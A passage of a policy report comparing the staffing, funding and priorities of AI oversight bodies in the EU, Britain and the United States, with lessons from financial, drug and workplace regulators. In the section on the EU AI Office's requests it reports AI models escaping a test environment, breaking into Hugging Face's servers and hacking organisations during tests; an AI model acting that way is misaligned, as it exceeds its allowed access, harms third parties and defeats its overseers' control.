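The estimate of 53 also predates the final law. It includes no work on the bans added after the proposal, and it assumes fewer exceptions than legislators adopted. It is hard to say whether the final remit needs more or fewer people than the Commission planned. The Office didn't need all of the planned staff in August 2026, since the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

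The new work was to cost about €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Most of this money was to come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Commission justified using this fund by saying that the amendments would help speed up the development and use of AI in Europe. Paying for enforcement from a budget meant to promote AI resembles the mixed missions of the Minerals Management Service, although nothing suggests that the arrangement has made the Office more lenient.

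Legislators added a promise that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". But it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it doesn't bind those who set the budget each year. The Office has no obvious way to enforce its legal claim to enough staff.

### The size of the safety unit

Published counts of the Office's safety staff differ slightly. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, some time before the enforcement powers took effect. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 staff.

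| Reported by | Date | Whole Office | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pisonero Hernández, from Virkkunen's reply | Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 |
| The Next Web | Late July 2026 | Not given | 36 |
| Soares, from a Commission official | 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 |

The counts most likely differ because people joined and left, or because one count included vacancies or seconded experts and another did not. The differences are too small to show that the unit was shrinking. About 40 people, a little over a quarter of the Office, were working on AI safety when enforcement began.

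Soares also reports that 34 people worked in the Office's regulation and compliance team. Together with the safety team, that made 72 people, about half of the Office's 145 staff. The rest worked in four other teams, so the total overstates how many people are available to enforce the Act.

Many people outside the Commission thought these numbers too low. According to The Next Web, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 to warn that the Office's resources did not seem to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. That would be about four times the size of the safety unit in July 2026, or slightly more than twice the size of the safety and compliance teams combined.

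Even with more money, the Office might not find enough qualified evaluators. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even thinner than the unit itself. The Commission budgeted about €4.9 million for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts in 2027, or roughly €101,000 each. Leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers far more. Only five of the 53 posts were for permanent officials, although the final law calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. If the new posts go mainly to lawyers and case handlers, who are easier to find, the Office could meet its total staffing target without gaining many evaluators.

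### The first requests for information

The Office first used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests for information into two sets. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Office sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

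Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more credible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission's early August announcement came before the requests, so it cannot confirm either date. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

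Counting requests could understate how much attention the Office gives to catastrophic risk compared with copyright. The Office can send much the same letter to 30 companies that have failed to publish a document, while studying how one leading developer tests its models could take months. To use invented figures, if checking a training summary took 20 hours and reviewing a developer's safety work took 500, 30 summaries would take 600 hours and five safety reviews would take 2,500.

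The requests about training data are also poor evidence that the Omnibus drew attention away from serious risks. The original Act already required providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Office would have had to enforce that duty even if its remit had not grown.

The Office seems to have chosen these 30 companies partly because they had not cooperated. Christoph notes a similar approach in the Commission's guidelines, under which companies can expect more trust and fewer requests if they sign its voluntary code of practice. Focusing on uncooperative companies saves staff time, but it carries the risk that the Financial Services Authority ran when it rewarded RBS for good behaviour with lighter supervision. On safety, the Office has so far questioned cooperative companies too. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI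 and Anthropic, which have both signed the code, among the recipients of its requests for information.

### What followed the requests

The safety requests followed several security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog".

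In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report by the German news site Heise that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. The Office would then depend less on what developers choose to tell it. This is also the clearest sign of investment in proactive work, although the report gives no date for the first test and no staff numbers.

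On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. More than two months after sending its earlier requests, the Office was still analysing the replies.

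Virkkunen added that the Office could also open investigations, which suggests it had not yet opened one against either company. A slow start doesn't necessarily mean that staff were busy with minor matters. Christoph points out that a larger and more experienced team handled the Commission's first cases against large platforms under the Digital Services Act, and those cases produced no fines in their first year.

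### Opposite fears about the Office's priorities

Some fear that the new duties will weaken the Office's work on systemic risk. Christoph writes that they "compound the resourcing challenge". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies that develop the most capable models. She estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

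The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has the opposite worry, that dramatic safety incidents will crowd out work on other rights and harms. That would be further evidence that regulators can protect work on serious cases when they are free to choose their priorities, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors did after 2008. But it would not make the neglect of other harms any more acceptable to the people who suffered them.

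What happened in the first few months somewhat supports each fear. The Office pursued more than 30 companies over training summaries while AI agents were breaking into other firms' computers. But the follow-up questions Virkkunen described in November were all about those agents, as were most of her public comments on enforcement. Both episodes are little evidence of the Omnibus's effect, since the training summaries and the agents fall under the original remit.

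Safety and rights also overlap more than this dispute implies. The Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. Harmful manipulation is both a banned practice and a systemic risk, so one investigation could address both safety and rights.

Dramatic incidents may also distort priorities within the work on catastrophic risk. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen said the risks currently lay mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious danger for the future. Touzet thought it reasonable to start with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control merely because they had produced no visible "warning shot". The Office itself has to look for the danger of a model helping with a pathogen, because nobody complains about that as companies do when an AI agent breaks into their servers.

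### Why the record cannot yet settle the claim

The Office gained its wider remit and its powers over models on the same day, 2 August 2026. Before then it could not compel a company to hand over documents, so its serious enforcement work was bound to increase afterwards. If it carries out more evaluations in 2027 than in 2025, that won't show that the new duties did no harm, because it might have carried out even more without them. The attack on Hugging Face, weeks before the change, makes the comparison harder because it would have made safety a higher priority for the Office under any remit.

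To track the new work, the Commission proposed to monitor the number of AI systems under the Office's supervision and the number of companies that ask to use its sandbox. Both figures measure demand for the new tasks, and neither would fall if staff stopped evaluating dangerous models. The Commission planned its first review of the new arrangements for August 2029.

To judge whether the new tasks have displaced safety work, an outsider would need to know how many hours the safety unit spent on evaluations, incidents and the new tasks, how many evaluations it planned, and how long each one took. It would also help to know which teams lost the 15 people the Commission meant to redeploy, and when the 38 new staff arrived. The Office could publish all of this without revealing anything about a particular company.

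A better test may come on 2 December 2027, when the rules for many high-risk systems begin to apply. By then the Office will have had its powers over models for 16 months, so a fall in the hours it spends on evaluations would be easier to link to the new work. If the Office has filled the 38 posts, the claim about fixed resources will remain untested. If most are still empty, the Office will have a good deal of new work and hardly any new staff, which is close to the conditions the claim describes.

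## How AI oversight bodies in the United States and Britain are mandated and funded

The EU gave one office both its powers over the most advanced models and the job of supervising a long list of ordinary products. Britain and the United States keep these jobs more separate. Each has a small technical body that tests advanced models but cannot compel companies to do anything. In the United States, the power to sue companies and demand their documents belongs to agencies with much broader mandates, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states' attorneys general. These bodies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a broad mandate. But the FTC took on a new duty on a known date after Congress had cut its budget, so its case comes unusually close to the conditions of the claim.

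### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks and commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model or block a release, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. The institute reports that it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT says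 the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute handles no complaints or applications, so minor cases can't take up its staff's time as they did at England's Building Safety Regulator. But if the staff find a serious fault, they cannot order the developer to fix it.

The new name seems to have changed the description of the institute more than its research. In 2024 its staff were already testing whether models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Its founding plan also covered AI's effects on society, such as biased outputs. Bias no longer appears among the AI Security Institute's examples of its research areas, but two of the examples go well beyond weapons and hacking. "Human influence" concerns how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy, and "societal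 resilience" concerns how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. However, the list doesn't show how many people work on each topic, so staff may still have moved towards security.

### From a safety institute to a centre for innovation

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the statement calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Like the British institute, CAISI tests companies' models by agreement.

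NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for CAISI:

- helping AI spread through the American economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The first two areas are about getting more people to use American AI, so CAISI has a conflict like the one at the Minerals Management Service. If CAISI's staff found a serious fault in a leading American model, publishing the finding would help security but might hurt sales. Because CAISI can't order a company to do anything, the conflict would affect which models its staff chose to test and what they published.

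CAISI's published work has changed more than the British institute's. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the evaluation in a letter and described the ability to evaluate advanced AI as increasingly critical. Examining a rival country's models can reveal real dangers, but it is a different job from checking American models before millions of people use them. CAISI may still do many of these checks without publishing the results.

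### CAISI's budget and the work it would buy

According to Federal Budget IQ, which quotes the instructions, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, of which "up to" $10 million was for expanding its work through CAISI. The CAISI money was not ring-fenced, because NIST could have spent less than $10 million on CAISI and still followed the instructions. A letter from U.S. House members (2026) describes the same sum simply as "allocated" to CAISI.

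NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is about $86 million, nearly eight times as much. The submission lists 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work in 2026 but gives no separate figure for CAISI.

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by $16 million, to $27 million, and pay for 34 new posts. Sixteen of these would be for AI researchers, research engineers, evaluators and specialists in cyber attacks, with salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. Salaries and benefits would account for about a third of the increase in the first year. Most of the rest would go on outside contracts, equipment, communications and grants.

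Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the requested total as $28 million. The extra million probably arises because they appear to count the whole rise in NIST's AI budget, from $56 million to $73 million, as an increase for CAISI. The budget submission first deducts about $0.9 million for inflation.

With the increase, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports on advanced models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with targets of four and five without it. These targets count only published reports. A confidential test that led a company to fix a dangerous fault before release would not count, and a quick report on a harmless model would count as much as one on a dangerous model that took a year. The multitask model implies that staff under such a target would favour short, publishable evaluations.

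The increase had support in both the executive branch and Congress. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But by June the House's draft budget gave NIST's laboratories $725 million, 14 per cent less than in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal, so any increase for CAISI would have to fit within a smaller total. The administration's request would cut NIST's quantum research by 32 per cent and its biotechnology work by 35 per cent. As with the FBI after 2001, resources would move from ordinary work to a newer security priority. Some of the biologists affected by the cuts might have been able to help test models for biological risks.

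### The FTC and its millions of complaints

The FTC has enforced American competition law since 1914 and protected consumers from unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, it now has duties under more than 80 laws. In the 2025 fiscal year its staff dealt with gym memberships that customers could not cancel, employment contracts at a pet cremation company, and a $35 billion software merger.

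Many of the FTC's cases involve small losses to a great many people. Amazon, for instance, agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds over claims that it had enrolled millions of customers in its Prime subscription without their consent. The FTC's AI cases that year were mostly about false advertising. It accused Workado of promoting its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when the detector was 53 per cent accurate in independent testing.

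The FTC receives more minor complaints than any other regulator considered so far. Its consumer response centre handled over 3.7 million reports and inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year. In testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) also counted more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls. In the same fiscal year, it filed 40 consumer protection cases in federal court, or roughly one for every 90,000 reports and inquiries.

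That many reports would overwhelm a European data protection authority, which has to establish what happened in each case. The FTC can instead store them in a database, where its own staff and nearly 2,400 outside users in law enforcement can search for patterns, some of which lead to large cases.

The FTC has less flexibility in its merger work. Companies planning large mergers must notify it and then wait a fixed period before completing the deal, so its staff must review these mergers by a deadline. According to FTC figures, merger enforcement takes up 224 of the 451 staff who work directly on competition.

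### A new duty to protect victims of intimate images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites and apps to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of the victim's request. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) began enforcing this requirement and opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore their requests.

In the preceding days, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, about their obligations. CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reports that the companies face fines of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC then wrote to 12 more websites, some of which offered "nudify" tools that make nude images of real people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission assessment of compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

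Like cases under the EU's new bans, these cases are grave for the victims, but each usually concerns one person's images. Many such cases are also likely. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that enforcement on this scale would need staff and technology comparable to a major social media company's, and that regulating how platforms moderate content was "not something they're used to doing".

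The FTC told Congress that it would "open investigations and bring lawsuits against any non-compliant websites", but this promise does not oblige it to act on every complaint. Under *Heckler*, American courts would presumably let the agency choose which complaints to pursue. Politicians can still make complaints hard for the agency to ignore. The law is a priority of the First Lady, and a victim whose images stay online attracts much more sympathy than an inspector who wants more time for AI laboratories.

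### Whether the money came with the duty

Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the new law would require more resources. His written statement says the law would "significantly expand" the FTC's authority (Ferguson, 2025). According to CyberScoop's *FTC wants a new, segregated software system to police deepfake porn* (2025), he wanted a separate computer system for the images, some of which would show child sexual abuse, and specialist staff who could cope with the psychological toll of viewing them. He said the work would require "meaningful investments" but did not name a sum (Mintz, 2025).

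Congress then cut the FTC's budget by about 10 per cent for the 2026 fiscal year, during which enforcement began. The FTC's budget justifications list no separate sum for the Act in 2026 or 2027. For 2027 the FTC requested $1.01 million more than its 2025 budget, all of it for a pay rise ($700,000) and a government personnel system ($310,000). The request is $43.1 million more than the 2026 budget, and the FTC could spend some of that increase on the Act if Congress agreed.

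| | 2025 fiscal year | 2026 fiscal year | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $425.7 million | $383.6 million | $426.7 million |
| All staff (FTE) | 1,224 employed | 1,100 approved | 1,183 |
| Consumer protection staff (FTE) | 583 budgeted | 551 proposed | 583 |

The 1,100 comes from Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, and the 551 from the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The later FTC document lists 1,183 staff for 2026 because it used the 2025 budget as its baseline, and its two columns show no change in staff. The FTC's actual staff in 2026 may differ from both figures.

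If the new website brought in 20,000 complaints a year and each took two hours (both figures are invented), the FTC would need 40,000 hours, or 25 staff working 1,600 hours each. Together with the 32 consumer protection posts it proposed to cut, this would leave 57 fewer people for its other consumer work, or about a tenth of the original 583. The FTC could reduce this loss by reading complaints more quickly or moving staff from competition cases.

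Fees don't solve this problem, even though they would cover 71 per cent of the 2027 budget. Most come from companies that notify the FTC of mergers. When these fees rise, the Treasury contributes less, so the FTC doesn't automatically have more to spend. The FTC has $18 million in fees reserved for the registry of people who don't want telemarketing calls and for related enforcement, but no similar fee pays for work on intimate images.

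Congress has occasionally relieved the FTC of duties without repealing them. A 1991 banking law gave the agency several tasks for which, the FTC says, it had neither the resources nor the expertise. Since 1992 Congress has used the budget to bar it from spending money on some or all of them. Congress can therefore prevent a minor duty it won't fund from taking staff away from other work. It has not done this for the Take It Down Act, and probably won't, because the act is popular.

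### The investigation of AI laboratories

The FTC took on a much larger AI case despite its new duty. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began that summer, soon after enforcement of the Take It Down Act began. The FTC has since sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that these cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also reportedly plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives.

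Neither of the technical institutes could have issued such a demand, but the FTC has to fit its safety concerns into consumer law. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency has broad authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that exaggerates its chatbot's safety could well have deceived its customers. It is less clear how this law would apply to a model that helps a customer make a pathogen, since the victims may never have used the product and the customer got what he wanted.

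The investigation is only weak evidence against the idea that a regulator with a broad mandate and a falling budget will always drift towards minor cases, because the cyber attacks by AI agents had made headlines and the FTC would have found them hard to ignore. The FTC's choice of cases in a year without such headlines would be a better test. The FTC has not published how many people work on the investigation or what they would otherwise have been doing. Its privacy division, whose skills seem relevant to cases about both AI companies and intimate images, would stay almost the same size in 2027, with 71 full-time staff (MLex, 2026).

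### State laws on frontier AI

Several states have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also describe how they use outside experts to assess risks, but they don't have to hire an independent auditor. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law charges developers no fee, so enforcement depends on the state's ordinary budget.

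New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, and the attorney general can sue them. The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, so it has experience with industry-funded regulation. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

California's SB 53 applies to only a few companies. The attorney general's lawyers, who enforce it, also handle consumer fraud, pollution and much else, and can decide which cases deserve their time. New York's specialised office should be less likely to set AI work aside for other cases, provided it gets its own staff. In the meantime, states have also used older laws against AI companies. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging violations of consumer protection laws.

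Outside auditors could save a small state office many hours, as the EU's testing bodies do for the AI Office. But if developers chose and paid their auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, as some building regulators had before the Grenfell fire. State officials would also need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit, so they could not hand over all the work.

### How many companies and harms one regulator should cover

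In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should apply to a few large companies. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. They object to laws that apply to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, because more ordinary models will pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper. This could divert regulators from the most worrying risks, which they think is especially dangerous because the government has so little technical expertise.

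A fixed threshold can also miss powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Regulators might end up auditing how companies count their computing power without making anyone safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. Touzet similarly argued for concentrating the EU AI Office's staff on a few developers.

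But a regulator that covers few companies could still have many cases. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, and if a law required the regulator to answer each of their complaints, a single company's customers could overwhelm it. Limiting the number of firms would save time on working out who is covered, but legislators would still have to limit what the regulator must do about each firm. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

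The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted one central regulator with a wide scope. It argued that general-purpose models can do harm in any industry, so nobody would be responsible for the whole risk if airline regulators oversaw AI in aircraft and medical regulators oversaw AI in hospitals. The group's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) proposes that the regulator sort models into tiers by capability and impose stricter rules on the more capable ones. The regulator is meant to act before models are released and to avoid duplication between agencies.

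Both this proposal and Ball and Ramakrishnan's would put the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable systems. They differ mainly over the lower tiers. A central regulator could notice a danger in a modest model that specialists in frontier AI would miss, the kind of gap that worried Lee. But it could spend most of its time on the lower tiers if the law required it to approve every product.

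Others prefer different bodies for different harms. According to the Center for AI Policy, the technology companies NVIDIA and IBM suggested leaving each use of AI to the regulator of the industry concerned. These regulators already know their industries, and a frontier body would not have to deal with faulty medical software. The British and American arrangements resemble this in that they divide testing from enforcement. The drawback is that the people who know most about dangerous models have no legal powers, while the FTC has powers but its staff mostly handle fraud and competition. Neither group can do the whole job unless they work together closely.

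Kolt recommends a portfolio of regulatory strategies, so that they don't all fail for the same reason. His claim that far fewer resources go to large-scale harms than to well-documented ones seems to support creating a separate body for large-scale harms. But he attributes this neglect mainly to commercial pressure, the culture of AI research and people's tendency to overlook rare events, rather than to competition for officials' time. He notes, for example, that only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. His comparison has also become less certain since the creation of bodies such as the British institute, and no one has published comparable totals of what governments now spend on each kind of harm.

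In the following table, "not established" marks cells for which there is no adequate evidence.

| Body or law | Mandate | Duty to act on individual cases | Funding | Observed priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing; no regulatory powers | None | £66 million a year from the government | Security risks, with some wider work on society; staff time on each not established |
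| CAISI | Testing, standards and support for American AI; no regulatory powers | None | About $11 million a year; $27 million requested | Published work on Chinese models; balance of unpublished work not established |
| FTC | Competition and consumer protection under more than 80 laws | Deadlines for mergers; broad discretion over complaints | $383.6 million in 2026, from fees and the Treasury; no separate sum for intimate images | Fraud, competition, intimate images and, since summer 2026, AI laboratories; staff time on AI not established |
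| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from large frontier developers | The attorney general can choose cases | State budget; amount not established | Not established |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious risks from large frontier developers | Not established | Not established | None yet; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier AI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

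## Ways of protecting work on serious cases, and how they have fared

The bodies that oversee advanced AI are too new to show which arrangements keep staff working on serious cases, but older regulators have tried several. Legislators have moved minor duties to another agency, reserved money for particular work or let officials decline cases. Managers have changed how they count inspections and how they decide whom to inspect. Few evaluators measured how these changes affected work on rare disasters, so most of the evidence is about more ordinary harms.

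### Two regulators in place of one

After Northern Rock and RBS failed, Parliament abolished the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and two new bodies took over its work in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, insurers and credit unions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The people watching a large bank's capital would no longer also have to review its customer service, as the FSA's RBS team had.

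The split left the FCA with both kinds of work, supervising firms' conduct and their soundness. According to the National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014), an audit for Parliament, the PRA was responsible for 1,700 firms. The FCA oversaw the conduct of 26,000 firms and the soundness of 23,000 that the PRA didn't cover. The PRA's specialists thus supervised the banks and insurers, whose failure could do the most damage, while most small firms still had one regulator for both.

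A year later, on 1 April 2014, the government made the FCA, the conduct regulator, responsible for consumer credit. This added almost 50,000 firms and raised its total to about 72,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation redress and advice 2014* (2015). If the FSA had still existed, it would have had to absorb these firms while supervising Britain's largest banks. Instead, the PRA supervised those banks and did not take on consumer credit. This is the clearest benefit of the split, though it doesn't show how well the PRA used its freedom from such work.

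The National Audit Office put the two regulators' combined cost for 2013 to 2014 at £664 million, which was £127 million, or 24 per cent, more than the FSA had cost the year before. The regulators told the auditors that the money went on more front-line staff, new computer systems, premises and support services. According to a news report, *Audit Office warns of brain drain from City watchdogs*, most of the increase was at the FCA, and the PRA cost less than the FSA would have spent on supervising soundness. If that is right, dividing the work did not make prudential supervision more expensive.

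Early evaluations were cautiously favourable. The regulators wanted supervisors to rely more on their own judgement about future risks, and Insurance Times' *The FCA and PRA will cost 24% more than their predecessor* reports that the auditors thought this approach had begun to bring benefits. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, saw "encouraging signs" but said the regulators still had to show that the extra cost was worthwhile. Conduct work doesn't seem to have suffered. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2014) reports that the FCA opened at least 70 investigations in roughly its first year, compared with 49 in the FSA's last.

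However, the split did not cause all of the improvement. Well before it closed, the FSA had enlarged the team supervising RBS. The change in outlook after the crisis and the larger budget would probably have strengthened supervision under a single regulator too.

The same bank now answers to two regulators, the FCA and the PRA, whose aims sometimes conflict. For instance, if the FCA makes a bank compensate its customers, the payments reduce the capital that the PRA wants the bank to hold. The auditors recommended that the two regulators collect evidence from their experience of managing such conflicts, according to Mondaq's *First statutory audit report of FCA and PRA published* (2014).

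Keeping experienced people was also difficult. The Herald reported that more than a third of the FCA's staff had worked for it or the FSA for less than two years. At the PRA, 11.7 per cent of staff left in 2013, and it had rated 26 per cent of those who resigned as high performers. The split may not have caused these departures, but a reorganisation that prompted some specialists to leave would seriously weaken a regulator with only a few dozen of them.

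### Fees that only paid for drug reviews

Legislators can also keep an agency intact and reserve money for its most important work. The best-studied example is the FDA. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains that the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, and had to add them to the money it already spent on reviews. At first the fees could not pay for monitoring drugs already on sale.

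GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that new drugs had reached American patients sooner, as Congress intended. But Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reports that a Health Affairs study by researchers at Michigan and Harvard found that the programme had no effect on approval times, although companies had paid about $1 billion in ten years. Both findings could be right if reviews sped up because the FDA had more reviewers, regardless of who paid them.

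But GAO found that a smaller share of the FDA's funds remained for its other activities. One reason was that the law protected the FDA's existing spending on reviews as well as the fees. Suppose Congress gives an agency $300 million a year, and the agency spends $100 million of it on reviews. If spending on reviews has to rise by 3 per cent a year to keep up with costs, but the total stays the same, reviews will take $134 million after ten years. Everything else will have fallen from $200 million to $166 million, before allowing for inflation. During years of flat budgets, the FDA similarly took money from other programmes to keep up its spending on reviews.

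The fees protected the FDA's review of drug applications, but not the monitoring that can reveal rare harms. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that kills one person in 20,000, and the FDA may learn of it only by monitoring the drug after approval. Reviewing an application is reactive work, with a company waiting for the answer. Monitoring is closer to the proactive work that regulators already tend to neglect, and the fees made that neglect more likely.

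GAO also found that the programme had contributed to heavier workloads, more resignations and less training for reviewers. It found too that the rate at which companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons had recently risen. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the fees were partly to blame. In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, Lurie (2002) cited the group's survey of FDA physicians, who had opposed the approval of 27 drugs that the agency approved over three years. But few drugs are withdrawn, so the rate can rise by chance, and new drugs may have become riskier for reasons unrelated to the fees.

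Congress took ten years to partly correct the problem. In 2002, it renewed the programme for five years and let the FDA spend some of the fees on safety after approval. HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* reports that the fees would total about $1.2 billion over the five years, up from $700 million under the previous version, and would help double the number of staff who monitor approved drugs, to 200.

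### Deadlines that came with the money

Drug companies wanted quicker decisions in return for their fees, so the FDA agreed to deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals then bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems once patients were taking them. Some later left the market, and others had to carry new warnings.

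The likely explanation is that reviewers who were running out of time approved some drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer. But difficult applications may also take longest to review, and some of those drugs might have caused trouble even if reviewers had not been rushed. Either way, nobody could have seen the problem from the FDA's record of meeting its deadlines. Huang found something similar in the courts of appeals, where judges with heavy caseloads kept deciding cases but overturned fewer rulings.

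The invented AI regulator from the theory section could make both mistakes. Suppose developers pay it a fee that covers ten more evaluations a year, at 2,000 hours each. If one evaluation in five finds a serious fault, following up the two faults found will take 8,000 hours in total. If the fee covers only evaluations, the regulator has to take those hours from its other work or leave the faults without follow-up. If the fee also comes with a promise to finish each evaluation within, say, 60 days, the evaluators have a reason to stop looking when the time runs out.

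### More credit for difficult inspections

An agency that counts inspections gives its staff a reason to do easy ones. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tried to fix this in 2015 by replacing the count with "enforcement units". ISHN's *OSHA to change the way it plans inspections* reports that the agency wanted to give more weight to inspections that took more time and resources. A routine inspection counted as one unit, a workplace-violence inspection as three, and a process-safety inspection, meant to prevent explosions such as the one at Texas City, as seven (Mondaq's *OSHA updates its Field Operations Manual*).

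OSHA (2019) gives the formula for these weights in *Revision to the OSHA Weighting System*. It compares each kind of inspection with the average, which took 36 days from start to finish and 27.8 hours of work:

weight = ½ × (D/36 + H/27.8)

where D is the number of days and H the number of hours that an inspection of that kind takes on average. If a complex inspection takes 180 days and 250 hours, its weight is ½ × (5 + 9) = 7.

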